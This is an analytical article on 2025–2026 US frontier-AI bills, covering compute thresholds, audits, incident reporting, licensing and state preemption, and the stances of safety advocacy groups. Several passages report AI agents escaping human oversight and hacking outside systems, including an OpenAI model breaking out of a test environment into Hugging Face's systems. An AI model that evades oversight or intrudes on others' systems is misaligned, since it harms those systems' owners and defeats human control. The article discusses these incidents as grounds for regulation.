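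The second criticism is mostly right, but the bill gives the government a little more authority than MIRI's writer acknowledged. It defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start training an advanced system, and developers must hand over materials on request whether or not they have deployed the system. The secretary could therefore ask about a model that a company was using only internally, but would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill doesn't require the company to disclose it. A requirement to give advance notice of large training runs, like the one in the Commerce Department's proposed rule, could easily be added to S. 2938.

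### The groups and the bill's progress

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the only one of the five groups with a known statement on the bill. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, quoted its president, Brad Carson, who called the bill "a welcome show of bipartisan support for creating rules of the road" and "a serious attempt" at transparency, accountability and guardrails for the biggest developers. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reasonably reported that the bill had "earned plaudits" from the group. Carson's praise was not an endorsement, since he did not say that his organization supported the bill or ask Congress to pass it. He welcomed the fact that senators of both parties were proposing rules at all, after a year in which, as he put it, Congress had debated whether to do away with them.

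Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have made no known statements on S. 2938. Encode and the Future of Life Institute backed licensing in 2023, but that doesn't show what they thought of a weaker bill two years later. The announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), quotes only the two sponsors. In September 2026, all three groups (the Center for AI Safety through its Action Fund) joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but the letter does not name this bill.

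The Center for AI Policy had largely shut down before the bill appeared and has no known public statement on it. About two weeks before the senators introduced the bill, a former staff member wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that the Center "is no more", and knew of no other advocacy organization still developing detailed legislation of similar ambition.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Modern Action's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an online bill tracker, lists no later action. On 15 September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the sponsors had asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites.

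Hawley said that the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to wider calls for regulation by saying that companies could police themselves, and Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Roll Call found that no AI bill had a critical mass of support. S. 2938 has had no known vote and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

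### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

The bill's threshold has aged badly since 2025. Take a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and apply the executive order, the 2024 model law and S. 2938 to it in turn:

| | Compute threshold | The model's compute relative to it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Half | Report nothing about the model |
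| Model law of 2024 | 10²⁴ for medium concern | 50 times | Register the training plan and test monthly; get permits if the model scores 80% on a listed benchmark or is near the frontier |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Half | Nothing; it may release the model without taking part in the program |

Unlike the model law, S. 2938 would not take the AI model's abilities into account. If the developer later trained the same model with another 6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, the bill would presumably apply, although it doesn't explain how to add up separate rounds of training.

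This gap matters because models below 10²⁶ operations are no longer well behind the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less, and the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded 10²⁶. If so, S. 2938 would cover those models and miss many of the others. Other leading companies generally keep their figures secret, so nobody outside them can say how many of their models the bill would cover.

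Anthropic now recommends a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed a California AI law, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed that it trained its models more efficiently. Anthropic's recommendation deserves some credence because the change would likely burden Anthropic more than most other developers. The model in the example would be at five times the lower threshold.

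A 10²⁵ threshold in S. 2938, however, would require more companies to open their code, data and weights to the government, including some whose models were nowhere near dangerous. The 2024 model law reduced this problem by using tiers, but S. 2938 has only one level, so every covered developer faces all of its requirements.

The Center for AI Policy warned in its 2023 comments on the senators' framework that thresholds must adapt as training becomes more efficient. Hawley and Blumenthal evidently saw the problem too, because their bill requires the Energy Department to propose ways of keeping up with better algorithms. But the department could only make recommendations, and Congress would still have to enact a lower threshold.

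## The groups' demands on federal testing law in 2026

On 2 June 2026, while S. 2938 was still in committee, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The order is weaker than the reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025, since no company has to take part or share anything. It is also narrower, giving officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models to cover. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

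One clause rules out using the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump's adviser David Sacks pushed for that language. He also secured the 30-day limit and a voluntary design, though others in the talks had wanted a mandatory one.

Ten days later, the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called this a "de facto licensing regime" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.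 The Center for American Progress argued that this formalized government approval of releases.

The order still lets companies refuse, but a company that has watched the government pull a rival's model will find it hard to do so. The administration's system also lacks the protections of a proper licensing law, such as published standards and a right of appeal. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the system's opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

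Americans for Responsible Innovation appears to have applauded the June order. It is unclear how Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety responded.

### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about the AI law the chamber was drafting. The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (now Encode AI) and the Future of Life Institute. Groups with much broader interests also signed, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The Center for AI Policy, which had largely closed the year before, did not sign.

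The signers wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits of advanced models, with more examination before companies deploy them, whether internally or to the public. They wanted federal law to be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules. They called these demands the minimum for any federal framework, and mentioned whistleblower protections as one of several other measures that deserve attention.

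The signers began with the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other organizations' computers. They acknowledged that companies had since made voluntary agreements to show outsiders more of their work. But companies decide how much to disclose under such agreements, and the signers said that companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models. They concluded that transparency would fall short without "binding federal standards".

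This is a stronger case against voluntary disclosure than against a legal reporting duty, which a company could not drop when it became embarrassing. The better argument against a reporting duty is one the Center for AI Policy made in 2024, that reporting doesn't guarantee responsible behavior. The incidents also support that argument, because knowing about an escape does not prevent the next one.

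The letter names no bill or compute threshold, and it doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails an audit or which officials should see the results. Licensing is not among its demands. A law that fined companies for breaking a federal standard would meet those demands, as would one that required a permit for every release. The Future of Life Institute had called for licensing in 2024, so its signature shows the minimum it would accept but little about what it would prefer.

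### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed of the 2026 proposals, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. Many of the draft's 45 sections covered other subjects, such as schools and labor statistics. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors revised the part on frontier AI and introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July.

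The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three levels, and the duties add up from one level to the next:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register |
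| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed auditor for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies would fall in the top level. Violating the reporting and audit duties would cost up to $1 million a day.

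The report accompanying each new model must include every catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its safety framework, along with the results. But only large developers have to write a framework, so a smaller company without one could apparently train a model above the threshold and publish a report with no assessments. Executive Order 14110 had the same weakness. The bill effectively requires large developers to test, because their frameworks must explain how they check each model for dangerous capabilities, and the developers must follow those frameworks. Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each company would choose its own risk thresholds.

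The bill's incident reports would have mattered the week the sponsors introduced it, because one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did. The bill would require a developer to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model. The Canary Institute's writer thought that any escape from a test environment would count, but wanted the bill to define "loss of control" so that companies couldn't argue otherwise. The writer also pointed out that Commerce couldn't subpoena documents if a report left something out.

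The audits come closest to what the letter's signers wanted, since a company's auditor would have to be independent of the AI industry and would send its findings to Commerce and the company at the same time. If an auditor found a very large developer's safeguards against biological misuse too weak, the company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor would then have a week to judge whether it was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original findings, the company would have to publish a redacted copy of them and send Commerce a summary that included the auditor's opinion.

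But no clause clearly requires the company to fix the safeguards or hold back the model in the meantime. The penalties cover failures to hire an auditor, give it access or respond to it. Bullock had criticized the June draft for the same gap. Commerce might be able to close it by regulation, but he warned that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly.

The government could step in directly only in an emergency. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The Canary Institute's writer noted that this duty applies only to auditors of the largest developers, although the secretary's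 emergency power covers every frontier developer.

The bill counts later rounds of training toward the 10²⁶ threshold, which S. 2938 left unclear. But Commerce could raise the threshold and not lower it. This restriction is a serious mistake because several of 2026's frontier models fell below the threshold, and the Canary Institute planned to ask the sponsors to reverse it.

### The proposals of the autumn

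By early December, Trahan had revised the bill, and other members of Congress had put forward two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft on 2 December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would meet the letter's demands:

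| | Binding standards set by government | Mandatory independent audits | States free to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Only minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | Yes, for large developers | No, not on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | No | Yes, by independent verification organizations | Yes |
| MONITOR | Government approval before release | Yes, by independent verification organizations | Yes |
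| SAFE AI draft | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what the letter asked for. It would require models to meet the government's safety standards and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. These evaluators are not auditors in the usual sense, but the developer would not control them, which is what the signers cared about.

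The draft also goes well beyond the letter. It would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues called timing the draft's biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

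Schiff's bill is the one that includes licensing. Like the Center for AI Policy's model law, it would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues noted that this would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress must require every company to accept independent monitors, which the industry had suggested.

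Some supporters of FRONTIER think the government shouldn't write the standards. In a collection of endorsements from Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers whom the government can hold accountable for results. His argument is a good reason to keep technical limits out of a statute, but a regulator can revise its own standards, and the July version of FRONTIER already told Commerce to review its requirements for frameworks every year. A market of auditors also has a weakness, which Bullock described in discussing the Illinois law. Companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors compete to be undemanding. FRONTIER's licensing rules are meant to prevent this, but how well they work would depend on whether Commerce is willing to revoke licenses.

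Americans for Responsible Innovation is the only one of the groups with a known statement on any of these bills, and it concerns the July version of FRONTIER. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, its president, Brad Carson, was "pleased" that the sponsors had dealt with some of the public interest groups' criticisms, but said that "key concerns remain". The group objected to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers, but neither endorsed the bill nor opposed it outright. It is unclear whether Encode, the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety took a separate position on FRONTIER, or whether any of the groups has endorsed MONITOR or the SAFE AI draft. Although they signed the same letter, they might well rank the three proposals differently.

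### The dispute over preemption

Obernolte and Trahan presented preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, as a benefit of their bill. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and a cosponsor warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, had also used the word "patchwork" about the June draft. A company that releases one model nationwide doesn't want to write a different safety report for each state, and the federal government has far more capacity than any state to run a complicated audit program.

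The worry about 50 conflicting state laws was mostly about the future, though, because the patchwork was fairly small in 2026. California, New York and Illinois had laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and Bullock described their transparency requirements as substantially identical. The June draft repeated some of California's provisions almost word for word.

Bullock was also worried about the future, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He considered the Great American AI Act the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, but thought that enacting it as written would do more harm than good. For three years, the act would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No earlier preemption law uses that phrase, so its scope was uncertain. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever it claims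 to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same logic, a state rule for companies that deploy chatbots could be struck down if the only way to comply was to train the model differently.

On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material, and might also have overridden many states' rules on chatbots for children. Bullock worried more about the laws states had not yet written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and he feared the country would be stuck with its 2026 rules while the models became more dangerous.

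Bullock would have called the draft "a very reasonable compromise" if it had replaced only the states' transparency, audit and incident-reporting laws with strong federal versions. The July version of FRONTIER came close to this. According to the Canary Institute's writer, it preempted state laws on those three functions and made exceptions for matters such as the protection of minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected. The September letter ruled out even Bullock's compromise, because its signers wanted states to be able to go beyond federal law on any point. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", they wrote.

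Carson's position seems to have hardened during the year. In March, according to MacKenzie's *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230's Mistakes*, he warned senators against preempting state laws without a federal accountability framework. That left open the possibility that he would accept preemption in exchange for a good framework.

The groups were right to refuse the trade in July's FRONTIER bill. States would have lost the power to tighten their audit and reporting rules, while federal officials could not have lowered a compute threshold that was already too high. The bill also had no clause restoring the state laws if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, perhaps as compelled speech. The state laws would have stayed overridden with nothing in their place. The Canary Institute's writer, who liked most of the bill, thought that adding one sentence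 would fix this.

Refusing preemption may have lost some Republican support. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and he is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill, which leaves stronger state laws in place. But not every Republican insists on preemption. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, a Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling".

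### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of FRONTIER, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether FRONTIER was one of the eleven.

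In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and reported that AI safety advocates had widely criticized it. He thought the bill might make it legally harder for the government to stop a dangerous release.

As of 4 December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main proposals with a sponsor from each party, but its sponsors had not yet introduced it. If the bills lapse in early January along with S. 2938, their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Meanwhile, the administration has kept making its own demands. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
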